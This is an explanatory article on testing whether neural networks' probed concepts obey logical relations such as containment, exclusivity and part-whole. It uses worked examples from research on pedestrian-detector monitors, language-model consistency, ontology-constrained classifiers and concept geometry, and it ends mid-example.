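# Testing whether a model's internal concepts obey logical relations such as part-whole and exclusivity

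## Concepts, probes and the relations that can be checked

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens in those layers. One common method is to read concepts from the numbers inside the network. For example, a researcher can use the numbers produced while the network processes a photograph to estimate whether it shows a dog, a mammal or a wheel.

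A researcher with readings for several concepts can also check them against each other. Every dog is a mammal, nothing is both a mammal and a reptile, and a limb belongs to a body. If the readings for one animal are "dog" and "not a mammal", at least one of them is wrong, and the researcher can tell this without knowing what the photograph shows. The same kind of check works on language models, where the readings may concern whole statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

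### From activations to probabilities

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token. In this field, a concept is a property a person can name, such as "dog" or "true statement", that may be readable from activations.

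A probe is a small model that researchers train on activations to predict whether a concept applies. The simplest kind, the linear probe, goes back to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio in 2016, and it is only a weighted sum. If x is the list of activations and w is a list of weights of the same length, the raw score is

s = w · x + b

which means: multiply each activation by its weight, add up the results, and add a constant b.

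The weights come from labelled examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran labelled prompts through the language model, stored the activations from a layer near the middle, and adjusted the probe's weights to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply as the probability given to the correct label falls. For a linear probe, they average the score over all the tokens in the prompt. Their work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini, its public chatbot.

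Training a probe does not change the network's weights, and only the probe's accuracy on examples left out of training counts. For instance, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tested on held-out trials whether a probe could identify which of nine sentences the experimenters had injected into a model's activations. The probe never receives the text itself. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) compare probing to inferring, from a brain scan alone, whether someone considering a claim believes it.

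A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and its score measures how far along that direction an input lies. The probe therefore works well only if the network encodes the concept roughly as a direction. *Activations as Features* (2025) describes this as something researchers hope for, and cites earlier probing work which found that it held for sentiment, place and time.

Probes for vision networks work the same way, but can also show where the network detects a concept. An image network's activations usually form a grid that matches the layout of the picture, so a researcher can apply the same weighted sum at every position. The resulting map of scores shows where in the picture the activations indicate, say, an arm.

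A raw score s can be any number. Researchers convert it to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−s), which turns a score of 0 into 0.5 and a score of 2.2 into 0.9. To get a yes or a no, they pick a threshold, often 0.5, and count every value above it as a yes.

The output now looks like a probability, but it behaves like one only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. About nine in ten photographs that score 0.9 for "dog", for example, should show a dog. Calibration depends heavily on how the probe is trained. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, trained probes for body parts with several loss functions and recorded the worst gap between confidence and accuracy. This gap averaged about 0.15 with ordinary cross-entropy and about 0.62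 with Dice loss, which rewards overlap between the predicted and true regions.

Researchers can correct much of this afterwards, but the results still call for some caution. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) calibrate their probes but still treat the outputs as estimates of how far the activations support a statement, not as direct measurements of a degree of belief in the model.

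### The constraints as formulas

A constraint is a logical relation that the readings for two or more concepts or statements should satisfy. Three of the constraints follow from the elementary rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* states these rules for sentences: no probability is negative, a logical truth has probability 1, and the probability of "A or B" is p(A) + p(B) when A and B are incompatible.

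Containment means that everything that falls under A also falls under B. For example, all dogs are mammals, so p(mammal) equals p(dog) plus the probability of a mammal of another kind. That probability cannot be negative, so p(dog) ≤ p(mammal). If A and B are mutually exclusive, meaning they cannot both apply to the same thing, p(A) + p(B) is the probability of "A or B", which cannot exceed 1. Since "A or not A" is a logical truth, p(A) + p(not A) must be exactly 1. These derivations assume that the relation itself is certain, which is a safe assumption for dogs and mammals.

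Suppose three separately trained probes, applied to the same photograph of one animal, give readings of 0.9 for dog, 0.7 for mammal and 0.4 for reptile. A violation is a set of readings that breaks a constraint, and its size is the amount by which they break it.

| Relation | Constraint | Readings | Size of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment: dog, mammal | p(A) ≤ p(B) | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
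| Mutual exclusion: mammal, reptile | p(A) + p(B) ≤ 1 | 0.7 and 0.4 | 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 |
| Mutual exclusion: dog, reptile | p(A) + p(B) ≤ 1 | 0.9 and 0.4 | 1.3 − 1 = 0.3 |

The dog and reptile violation follows from the other two, so it adds no evidence. If dogs are mammals and mammals are never reptiles, then dogs are never reptiles, and the 0.3 here is the sum of the 0.2 and the 0.1. Anyone who counts violations over a large hierarchy of concepts will count many of them several times.

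Negation is not in the table because testing it requires a separate reading for the negated statement. If a researcher calculates p(not dog) as 1 − 0.9, the two numbers add up to 1 by construction, so the check cannot fail. It can fail if the researcher measures the second number independently, for instance by using a contrast pair, where the model receives a statement and its negation as separate inputs. If "this is a dog" then scores 0.9 and "this is not a dog" scores 0.3, the scores add up to 1.2, a violation of 0.2. A mutual exclusion check also cannot fail if a single classifier divides a total of 1 among mammal, reptile and bird.

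### Why parts and wholes need more

The part-whole relation, between a component and the thing it belongs to, is easy to confuse with containment because both form hierarchies. A poodle is a dog and a dog is a mammal, while a piston is part of an engine and an engine is part of a car. In containment, both concepts describe the same object, since a poodle is itself a dog. A piston is a different object from the car and is not a kind of car, so p(piston) ≤ p(car) is false as a claim about a single object. A perfect probe would give a loose piston 1 for "piston" and 0 for "car".

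Schwalbe and Wirth's team write out what the rule has to be instead, for the example of heads and limbs:

BodyPart(p) → there is a q such that Person(q) and CloseBy(p, q)

Here p and q are positions in the image. If there is a body part at p, there must be a person at some position q near p. Without the requirement that q be near p, a photograph with a stray hand at the left edge and an unrelated pedestrian at the right would pass. The maximum distance that counts as near is a judgement, and it affects the result because maps of body parts are coarse and can extend beyond the person's outline.

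Part-whole rules also have exceptions, since dolls have arms, cats have eyes, and bicycles have wheels. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore word their rule as a claim about where limbs *usually* belong. Philosophers of language have long noticed that some generalisations allow exceptions and others don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, "dogs are mammals" seems to require every dog to be a mammal, while "a tiger is striped" allows exceptions.

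One can build exceptions into the part-whole rule. If a part appears without its whole with probability at most e, then p(part present) ≤ p(whole present) + e. But e is usually unknown, and it varies between image collections, being small for street scenes and large for a toy catalogue. A small violation of a part-whole rule may therefore correctly describe an unusual picture, whereas a violation of the rule that every dog is a mammal is always an error.

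The converse rule, "a person should have a visible body part", is a separate constraint with its own exceptions, such as someone under a blanket. Schwalbe and colleagues score such rules on graded readings using fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

### Consistency, coherence and accuracy

Yes-or-no verdicts are consistent if they can all be correct together. Probabilities are coherent if they could all come from one joint probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every complete way things might be. Herrmann and Levinstein ask that a representation be logically consistent when it stands for all-or-nothing belief, and that it obey the probability axioms when it stands for degrees of belief.

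The probes' verdicts can be consistent even when their probabilities are incoherent. With a threshold of 0.5, the probes classify the animal in the photograph above as a dog, a mammal and not a reptile, which is consistent. With a threshold of 0.8, they classify it as a dog but not a mammal, and with a threshold of 0.3, as both a mammal and a reptile. The probabilities are the same in all three cases, so the choice of threshold determines whether the verdicts reveal the incoherence.

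Incoherence is also a matter of degree. Dies and colleagues measure it as the distance to the nearest coherent set of numbers, expressed as a typical (root-mean-square) adjustment per reading. For the photograph, the nearest coherent readings are about 0.73 for dog, 0.73 for mammal and 0.27 for reptile, and the typical adjustment is 0.12. A pass-or-fail test would be a poor measure, because at most 0.21% of the pairs of statements they tested were exactly coherent in any setting, yet the median adjustment needed was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject matter.

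Accuracy is how closely the readings match the world. Coherent readings can still be inaccurate, but incoherent readings are always less accurate than they could be. We can measure each reading's error as its squared distance from the truth (1 if the concept applies, 0 if it does not) and add up the three errors. If the animal is a dog, the original readings have a total error of 0.26 and the corrected ones 0.21. If it is a reptile, the totals are 1.66 and 1.61. The corrected readings also have a smaller error for a cat and for a sparrow, so they are closer to the truth whatever the photograph shows. This is an instance of a general theorem, going back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, that for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set with a smaller squared error in every possible case.

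Probe readings can satisfy every logical constraint and still be wrong. Suppose a photograph shows an iguana and the probes return dog 0.9, mammal 0.95 and reptile 0.05. The readings are coherent and the verdicts are consistent, but all three verdicts are wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd. Nobody knows which it is, but it must be one or the other, so a researcher can test whether the readings for the two statements fit together, though passing the test would not show which statement is true.

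An accurate model can also be inconsistent. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, examined a classifier that judged whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It scored about 90% on a standard test. They then looked at triples of sentences P, H and Z where the classifier judged that P entails H and that H contradicts Z. Together these verdicts imply that P contradicts Z, but the classifier gave a different verdict on P and Z in about 46% of the triples. In each of those cases at least one of the three verdicts must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the inconsistency alone.

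Some philosophers doubt that we should expect coherence from language models. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), a model that properly captured contradictory training text ought to end up with contradictory beliefs, and it is unclear what a degree of belief would be in a language model. The point about training text has some force for contested matters, but much less for claims such as that dogs are mammals, on which texts hardly disagree.

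### Checks that are easy to pass

A probe that returned 0.5 for every concept on every input would satisfy containment (0.5 ≤ 0.5), mutual exclusion (0.5 + 0.5 ≤ 1) and negation (0.5 + 0.5 = 1), but its output would carry no information about the input. We therefore need to know how hard the constraints were to satisfy before counting a low violation rate in a model's favour.

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, measure how informative a constraint is. They use its truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the statements in the constraint. The constraint's informativeness, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of rows in which it holds. "If dog, then mammal" fails in only one of four rows (dog, not mammal), so it carries −log₂(3/4) ≈ 0.415 bits. An exclusive-or, which requires exactly one of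 two statements to be true, holds in two of four rows and carries 1 bit. A chain such as "if a retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, then a retriever is a mammal" holds in seven of eight rows and carries about 0.193 bits.

Exclusivity can mean "not both" or "exactly one". *Probabilistic Label Relation Graphs with Ising Models* (2015) uses "not both", which permits three of the four possible states of two labels. This constraint carries 0.415 bits, the same as an implication. Richardson and colleagues test exclusivity as an exclusive-or ("exactly one"), which is stricter and is appropriate only when one of the two options must be true. A sparrow, for example, is neither a mammal nor a reptile, so it satisfies "not both" but violates "exactly one".

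They also correct their scores for chance. They compute the probability that a constraint holds, subtract the share of truth-table rows in which it holds, and divide by the largest value that difference could take. For the photograph, "if dog, then mammal" fails when dog is true and mammal is false. If the two readings are treated as independent, the probability of this is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the constraint holds with probability 0.73. It holds in three of the four truth-table rows, so the chance level is 0.75 and the corrected score is (0.73 − 0.75) / 0.25 = −0.08, slightly worse than chance.

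With this correction, a probe that always returns 0.5 scores zero on every constraint. But the correction also penalizes justified uncertainty. If a blurred photograph warrants readings of 0.5 for both dog and mammal, those readings respect containment but still score zero, because the calculation multiplies them as though being a dog and being a mammal were independent. Richardson and colleagues, whose tests found that most pretrained models did poorly on negation, acknowledge this assumption as a limitation. The inequalities in the table above don't assume independence, so the two kinds of score measure different things and can disagree.

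An implication is also a weak test because it holds trivially whenever its first part is false. A photograph of a chair satisfies "if dog, then mammal" whether or not the mammal probe is correct. If the dog probe gives a probability of 0.01, the mammal probe can give any probability from 0.01 to 1 without violating the implication. A test set with few dogs will therefore produce few violations, however bad the probes are.

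Li and colleagues deal with this by reporting two rates. The global rate is the share of all examples that violate a constraint, while the conditional rate counts only examples where the first part of the constraint holds. For one classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, the global rate for a set of chain-like rules was 4.7% and the conditional rate was 14.9%. The conditional rate is about three times as high because it excludes examples that pass trivially. A model could lower its global rate by giving fewer verdicts that bring the rules into play, so a low global rate on its own is weak evidence that the model obeys them.

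Researchers disagree about whether a violation of a logical relation comes from a fault in the model or in the tool used to measure it. They also disagree about whether consistency can be used to identify what a model represents as true without labelled answers.

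## The case that broken rules reveal errors in a network

Engineers who must show that a driver-assistance system is safe have a practical reason to check logical relations. A camera network can miss a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked car even though its activations respond to the pedestrian's arm. If a probe detects an arm but the network's output contains no person, the two results break the rule that limbs belong to people, and software in the car can raise an alarm without needing a labelled image. On the verification view, a broken rule is a sign of an error in the network.

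The method comes from work at the car-parts supplier Continental and the University of Bamberg. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, explains why the car industry needs such a check. Safety requirements refer to things people can name, as in "eyes usually belong to an obstacle", but a detector takes in pixels and outputs a few classes. Earlier methods could only test rules about concepts the network already output, so a new rule could require new labels and retraining. Probes avoid this because a researcher can attach them to a trained network. Schwalbe treats it as an empirical question whether inconsistency indicates errors well enough to be useful.

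### From an arm to an alarm

Schwalbe and colleagues start with a trained object detector, a network that draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence score. They attach a linear probe for each of five body parts: eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle. They then enlarge each probe's score map to the size of the picture to get a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel.

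The labels for training these probes are fairly crude. MS COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, marks the positions of people's eyes and joints. The researchers drew discs at those points and lines along the limbs, with a width of 5% of the person's height.

They then calibrate the probes with a Laplace approximation, which estimates how uncertain each probe's weights are and uses this to reduce overconfidence in its outputs. This made little difference for probes trained with ordinary cross-entropy, whose worst calibration gap fell only from 0.146 to 0.140.

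The "person" reading needs no probe, because the detector already predicts boxes around people. Every pixel inside a predicted person box gets the box's confidence score, and pixels outside all such boxes get 0. The check therefore compares a reading from the middle of the network with the network's final output.

The full rule requires a person *near* the body part. The main experiments used only the same pixel, because the wider version took too much memory, although it had done better in preliminary tests. Under the narrower rule, every pixel that belongs to an arm, for example, should also belong to a person.

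Fuzzy logic can combine a body-part value of 0.9 with a person value of 0.7, which ordinary logic can't. It has several versions, whose formulas agree with ordinary logic when every value is 0 or 1.

| Logic | A and B | A or B | If A then B | "If A then B" for 0.9 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.8 |
| Product | a · b | a + b − a · b | 1 − a + a · b | 0.73 |
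| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) | 0.7 |

In Łukasiewicz logic the truth value is 1 − 0.9 + 0.7 = 0.8. In product logic it is 1 − 0.9 + 0.63 = 0.73. The alarm value for a pixel is 1 minus the truth value, so it is 0.2 in Łukasiewicz logic and 0.27 in product logic. As with the dog and mammal readings earlier, 0.2 is the size of the violation, and 0.27 is the probability of a violation if the two readings are independent.

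The choice of logic matters most when the probe is unsure. Two readings of 0.5 break no constraint, but they give an alarm value of 0.25 in product logic, compared with 0 in Łukasiewicz logic.

Product logic has a second form of implication, min(1, b/a), which gives 0.78 for the same 0.9 and 0.7. Schwalbe and colleagues dropped it after preliminary tests because it produced too many false alarms where both values are tiny. For example, where the network detects almost nothing, it might give 0.02 for a body part and 0.001 for a person. The ratio is then 0.05 and the alarm value is 0.95. With the same inputs, the version in the table gives an alarm value of about 0.02.

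Before any of this, an "or" merges the five masks into a single body-part value. Weak signals add up in this step, so in product logic, five readings of 0.1 combine to 0.41.

The result is a map of alarm values over the picture. The researchers average the map over every window of 33 by 33 pixels, so that single noisy pixels do not trigger an alarm, and use the highest average as the value for the whole picture. If this value exceeds a threshold, the monitor reports a problem. Schwalbe suggests that a car could then lower its confidence in the affected region, switch to another way of computing the answer, or pass the conflict to a component that can discard the output.

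### How well the alarm finds mistakes

Schwalbe and colleagues tested this on two detectors trained on MS COCO: Mask R-CNN, and EfficientDet D1, which is about a third the size and less accurate. They compared the alarms with the detectors' actual misses, which they found by checking predicted boxes against those drawn by human annotators. A picture counted as faulty if the detector missed at least half the pixels in any 33-by-33 window. The results below are for product logic with calibrated probes.

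| | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Global consistency | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| AUC, missed people, by pixel | 0.834 | 0.847 |
| AUC, missed people, by picture | 0.632 | 0.696 |
| AUC, false person boxes (second rule) | 0.930 | 0.985 |

Global consistency is the average truth value of the rule over all pixels and pictures. Both networks have nearly perfect scores, but most pixels show sky, road or furniture, where the rule holds trivially because there is no body part. The average alarm value is more informative. It is 0.009 for Mask R-CNN and 0.023 for EfficientDet, about two and a half times as high. EfficientDet did worse under every version of the rule the researchers tried, so the score seems able to rank networks. However, two networks are a small sample, and the absolute numbers mean little.

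The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen mistake gets a stronger alarm than a randomly chosen non-mistake. Guessing gives 0.5. The same easy background raises the pixel figures, since a patch of sky is neither a missed person nor likely to trigger an alarm. Whole pictures are harder, and a faulty picture gets a stronger alarm than a sound one only 63% or 70% of the time.

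For EfficientDet, the researchers also report results at specific thresholds. A sensitive setting caught at least 98% of the faulty pictures (recall), and at least 60% of its alarms were correct (precision). A strict setting raised precision to at least 95%, but its recall was only about 10%.

The sensitive setting is less impressive when compared with an alarm that goes off for every picture. Such an alarm catches every faulty picture, and its precision equals the share of pictures that are faulty. Schwalbe and colleagues put that share at 27.7% without saying which detector they mean. It is almost certainly Mask R-CNN, because that detector's best F10, a score that combines precision and recall but gives recall far more weight, is 0.975, exactly what the constant alarm would score with 27.7% of pictures faulty. EfficientDet's best F10 of 0.993 is what the constant alarm would score if about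 58% were faulty. If the true share for EfficientDet is anywhere near that, the sensitive setting's precision of 60% is hardly better than the constant alarm's. This objection does not apply to the strict setting, whose precision of 95% is well above 58%.

Fuzzy logic itself helped mainly when the threshold wasn't tuned. At the default threshold of 0.5, the yes-or-no version of the EfficientDet monitor had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.41, while the version using Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic scored 0.59. With the best threshold for each, the scores were 0.749 and 0.755. An engineer with enough labelled pictures to tune the threshold would therefore gain little from fuzzy logic.

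The second rule, the reverse of the first, is that a person should have a body part. It is meant to expose boxes that the detector has drawn where there is no person. The AUC is very high, but false boxes were rare, at 1.60% of Mask R-CNN's and 0.03% of EfficientDet's. If 3 of 10,000 boxes were false, an alarm that caught all 3 and went off for only 1% of the rest would have an excellent AUC but raise about 100 false alarms. The best F1 scores were therefore low, at about 0.25 for Mask R-CNN and 0.08 for EfficientDet in product logic. The yes-or-no version did slightly better on EfficientDet, at 0.12. The rule could be useful for picking pictures for a human to inspect, but not for rejecting detections automatically.

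### Network errors and probe errors

The verification view infers from conflicting readings that the network made a mistake, but the quality of the concept masks makes this inference uncertain. Overlap between a predicted mask and the true one, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover, would be 1 for a perfect mask. Even with the best threshold for each concept, it ranged from 0.18 for wrists to 0.44 for eyes with Mask R-CNN, and from 0.14 for ankles to 0.34 for eyes with EfficientDet. Some of this mismatch comes from the labels, which mark an arm as a line of fixed width that even an exact tracing of the real arm would not match. But much of it must be probe error, and a wrong probe reading can break the rule even when the detector has made no mistake.

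This is why the comparison with labelled misses is the main evidence. It shows that alarms coincide with real misses more often than chance would predict, whatever the state of the masks. It doesn't show that any particular alarm is a miss, which Schwalbe and colleagues list among the method's limitations. The method needs no labels once it is running, but they needed labels to find out whether its alarms could be trusted.

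The way alarms and misses are defined also raises the AUC. In product logic, the alarm value is the body-part reading multiplied by (1 − the person reading), and a miss by definition requires a low person reading. Pixels inside correctly detected people therefore get low alarm values and cannot count as misses. Whether the body-part masks can tell missed people from background remains to be tested. A separate network trained only to find arms could probably do that too. If it did equally well, an alarm would still show that the detector had missed someone, but it would not be evidence that the detector's own activations contained the arm. The experiments compare versions of the rule with each other, not with a separate body-part detector or with the detector's own uncertainty.

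The researchers also manually inspected the pictures with the lowest consistency. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box when an object in front of a person split the visible body into pieces. These are real faults that could be remedied, for example by adding similar pictures to the training data. Mask R-CNN also seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets, but some of these cases, such as a doll's arm, may be exceptions to the rule in which neither the detector nor the probe is wrong.

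The monitor also misses some errors. If a pedestrian in the dark leaves no trace in the network's activations, the body-part and person readings are both low, so the rule holds. This failure is as dangerous as any other missed pedestrian, but this kind of monitor can only find mistakes that the network makes after picking up the relevant evidence.

### Consistency as a property of learned relations

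The tests so far check a rule on the pictures at hand. In *Formalizing Consistency and Coherence of Representation Learning* (NeurIPS, 2022), Strömfelt, Dickens and colleagues ask what it would mean for a network to have learned a rule in general. In their networks, an encoder turns each picture into ten numbers, and each relation, such as "greater than" or "equal to", has its own decoder. The decoder takes the numbers for two pictures and returns a value between 0 and 1 for whether the relation holds.

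They measure how much probability the network gives to combinations of relations that obey the rules. Take one pair of pictures, with a reading of 0.9 for "greater" and 0.2 for "equal", and the rule that no pair is both. If the readings are independent, as the definition assumes, the forbidden combination has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The remaining 0.82 is the probability of the permitted combinations. A network is ε-consistent with a set of rules if the probability of forbidden combinations, over all the pictures and relations together, is at most ε.

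This definition is clean, but nobody can compute it at scale. Three pictures give nine ordered pairs, and with five relations there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, combinations to add up. Strömfelt and colleagues instead pick one instance of a rule at random and take the negative logarithm of the probability that it holds (0.198 in the example). They average this over many such picks, and a perfect score is zero.

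Their second term is "coherence". Two sets of pictures are ε-coherent if the same decoders are ε-consistent on both. The idea is that someone who understands "greater than" for numbers can also apply it to heights.

To test this, they trained networks to order handwritten digits by five relations: greater, less, equal, successor and predecessor. They then trained a new encoder on pictures of stacked blocks, where the position of a red block sets the order. They trained this encoder with only the "successor" decoder, keeping that decoder's weights fixed, then tested whether the other four decoders worked on the blocks without further training. They compared five decoder designs, each at four training settings.

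How well a network followed the rules on the digit pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the blocks. For rules that link several relations, the rank correlation between the consistency loss and accuracy on the blocks was 0.25. It should have been negative, because a lower loss should go with higher accuracy. When the researchers tested the rules on points sampled from the region around the encoded digits, the correlation was −0.77. For points further out, beyond any encoded digit, it was −0.60.

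These results give the verification view some support of a different kind, because rule violations predicted mistakes, though mainly when the researchers measured violations on unfamiliar data. A detector's good consistency score on a standard collection of photographs may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles unusual scenes. However, the correlation pools very different designs. The best design, which the researchers built for ordering tasks, compares two pictures by subtracting one position from another. It did well on both consistency and transfer, which accounts for some of the correlation. Because the decoders are part of the network, not probes added later, the experiment avoids the question of whether the measuring tool is at fault.

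### Training the rules into a classifier

If broken rules are errors, one would expect a network trained to break fewer of them to be more accurate. Flügel, Glauer and colleagues (2024) tested this in chemistry in *A fuzzy loss for ontology classification*. They used ChEBI, a large ontology (a formal catalogue of classes and the relations between them) for chemical substances. Their classifier takes a molecule written as a string of characters and predicts which of 997 classes it belongs to. ChEBI supplied 19,308 containment rules ("subsumption") and 31,416 mutual exclusion rules ("disjointness").

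The training objective includes an added penalty for each rule. The penalty is a · (1 − b) for containment of A in B, and c · d for mutual exclusion of C and D. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.7, the containment penalty is 0.27, the same as the product-logic alarm for a body part without a person. The same formula can therefore be used to monitor a network or to train it.

The penalty nearly eliminated violations. Without it, the classifier broke containment in 0.31% of the cases where it had assigned the narrower class, or about 13,000 times on the test set. With it, the number fell to between 81 and 247, depending on the version. Violations of mutual exclusion fell from 171 to none. The containment rate excludes cases where the classifier didn't assign the narrower class, so these trivial passes cannot explain the improvement.

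Accuracy did not improve. In the standard product version, the F1 score averaged over classes fell from about 0.65 to 0.59. In the Łukasiewicz version it fell to about 0.39, although that training run was unstable, so the logic may not be the cause. Flügel and colleagues attribute the drop to how the network resolves violations. A classifier that predicts "dog" but not "mammal" can remove the conflict by adding "mammal" or by dropping "dog". Narrow classes have few examples, so dropping them raises the training loss only slightly, and the standard penalty pushes the network equally hard in both directions. The researchers changed the penalty so that, for the worst violations, it pushed the broader class up four times as hard as it pushed the narrower class down. The average F1 recovered to 0.64, with hardly any more violations.

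They also trained on 200,000 unlabelled molecules, applying only the rule penalties to them. On a separate collection of hazardous chemicals, this reduced the containment violation rate to about 0.001%, from 0.67% for the classifier without penalties. It also lowered accuracy further on the labelled test set, where the average F1 fell to 0.50.

These violations appear in the classifier's own outputs, with no probe in between, so at least some broken rules come from the network itself. But the 13,000 violations were a tiny share of several million verdicts, and removing nearly all of them did not make the classifier more accurate and made most versions less accurate. Every violation contains an error, but checking for violations misses most errors. A network can also become more consistent by losing the specific judgements that make it useful, which would look like progress if consistency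 were the only measure.

### Rule checks on newer vision models

Schwalbe and colleagues applied logical rules to probes on a trained network. Little work from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat this test on newer vision or vision-language models, though several projects come close.

Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *When Rule Violations Are Rare*, check rules on learned visual concepts in pictures and videos. One rule is that any baby in a scene is in front of an adult who is watching it. Ordinary training data contain few or no violations, so the researchers create examples by joining the internal features of different pictures, pairing a concept that is true in one with a concept that is false in another. Across three datasets, an evaluator trained this way found violations better than a baseline that multiplies the concept probabilities as if they were independent. It still worked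 on one video collection where the individual concept readings were poor. However, the researchers treat a violation as a sign of an unusual picture. If a baby really is unwatched, a network that reports this is correct. A violation score alone therefore cannot show whether the network made an error or the scene is unusual.

Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, avoid training a probe for each concept. They build on Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), who designed a language for writing logical specifications about concepts in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*. Both groups use CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in a shared space, and learn a map from a small image classifier's activations into that space. They can then test statements about a class, such as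 "wheels are more strongly present than ears" for trucks. Hu and colleagues checked which statements held for a new picture and compared that pattern with the patterns for right and wrong classifications, which detected errors with about 80% accuracy. These statements rank concepts by strength, so a picture could satisfy all of them while breaking containment or mutual exclusion.

They also try to locate the error. If CLIP assigns the same class to the classifier's mapped activations as to the original picture, they conclude that the activations were fine and the error arose in the final decision layer. They attribute about 60% of ordinary misclassifications to that layer and the other 40% to the earlier layers. This comes closer to locating an error than anything in the original work, but it assumes that the map is accurate, since an error in the map would look exactly like an error in the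 earlier layers.

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) compares the accuracy of probes with the accuracy of the model's answers, and uses the difference to separate perceptual failures from cognitive ones. This is similar to comparing an arm probe with a person box, except that it compares a concept with an answer rather than with another concept.

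*Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) also provides evidence against treating violations as network errors by default. It uses logical rules to detect when someone has tampered with an input, and reports that concept readings rarely satisfy all the rules even for untouched inputs. The method therefore has to tolerate violations of the less important rules, or it could not tell tampered inputs from normal ones.

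*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It scores how often a picture's concept readings lead to the right eight-concept rule for its class. Across 12 networks, this score correlated slightly more strongly with the accuracy of the concept probes than with the accuracy of the classifier (rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.87). The gap was wider over a larger set of test conditions (0.91 and 0.79). One vision transformer classified 97.7% of pictures correctly, but its concept probes were right only 79.4% of the time and its rule score was 75.0%. A ResNet-50, an older design, classified only 39.0% correctly but had a similar rule score of 69.7%, because its concept probes were about as good as the transformer's.

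## The case that logical relations are built into the geometry of concepts

The checks so far compare readings for one picture or one molecule at a time. Other work looks for containment and mutual exclusion in the vectors that represent the concepts, independent of any particular input. If the vector for "mammal" always has a certain geometric relation to the vector for "animal", the network has in some sense stored the fact that mammals are animals. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) give the best-known version of this view in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They derive what the vectors should look like if a language model encodes concepts as directions, and test this prediction on more than 900 concepts.

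### Vectors that change one thing at a time

A language model's layers turn the text so far into a context vector h, and each token y in the vocabulary has a fixed vector g(y). The model scores y as the next token by taking the dot product h · g(y), and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities proportional to e^(h · g(y)). Adding a vector v to h therefore changes the score of each token y by v · g(y).

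Park and colleagues assign each concept the set of tokens that fall under it. The set for "mammal" includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". A concept is subordinate to another if its set is contained in the other's. These concepts describe what the model is about to write, unlike a probe for "dog" on a photograph, which describes the input.

They then require that a concept's vector change that concept and nothing else. Adding the animal vector to h must make animal words more likely. It must not change how likely mammal words are relative to bird words, or anything that can vary independently, such as whether the text is in English or French. A vector that also raised the probability of "dog" relative to "robin" would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

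Every animal token must therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector. If "dog" had a higher one than "robin", adding the vector would make "dog" more probable relative to "robin". For the same reason, all non-animal tokens must share a single lower value, and a suitable choice of origin makes that value 0. Park and colleagues scale the vector so that the value for animal tokens equals the vector's squared length.

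### Right angles and corners

A three-dimensional example satisfies all of these conditions. Suppose the only animals are mammals, birds and reptiles, with vectors (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and the animal vector is (1, 1, 1). The table gives the dot product of each token with three vectors.

| Token | Animal (1, 1, 1) | Mammal (3, 0, 0) | Mammal minus animal (2, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
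| "dog" (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| "robin" (0, 3, 0) | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| "lizard" (0, 0, 3) | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| "oak" (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector to h raises the scores of "dog", "robin" and "lizard" by 3 each. This makes each word about 20 times as likely relative to "oak" (e³ ≈ 20), while the three words' probabilities relative to one another stay the same.

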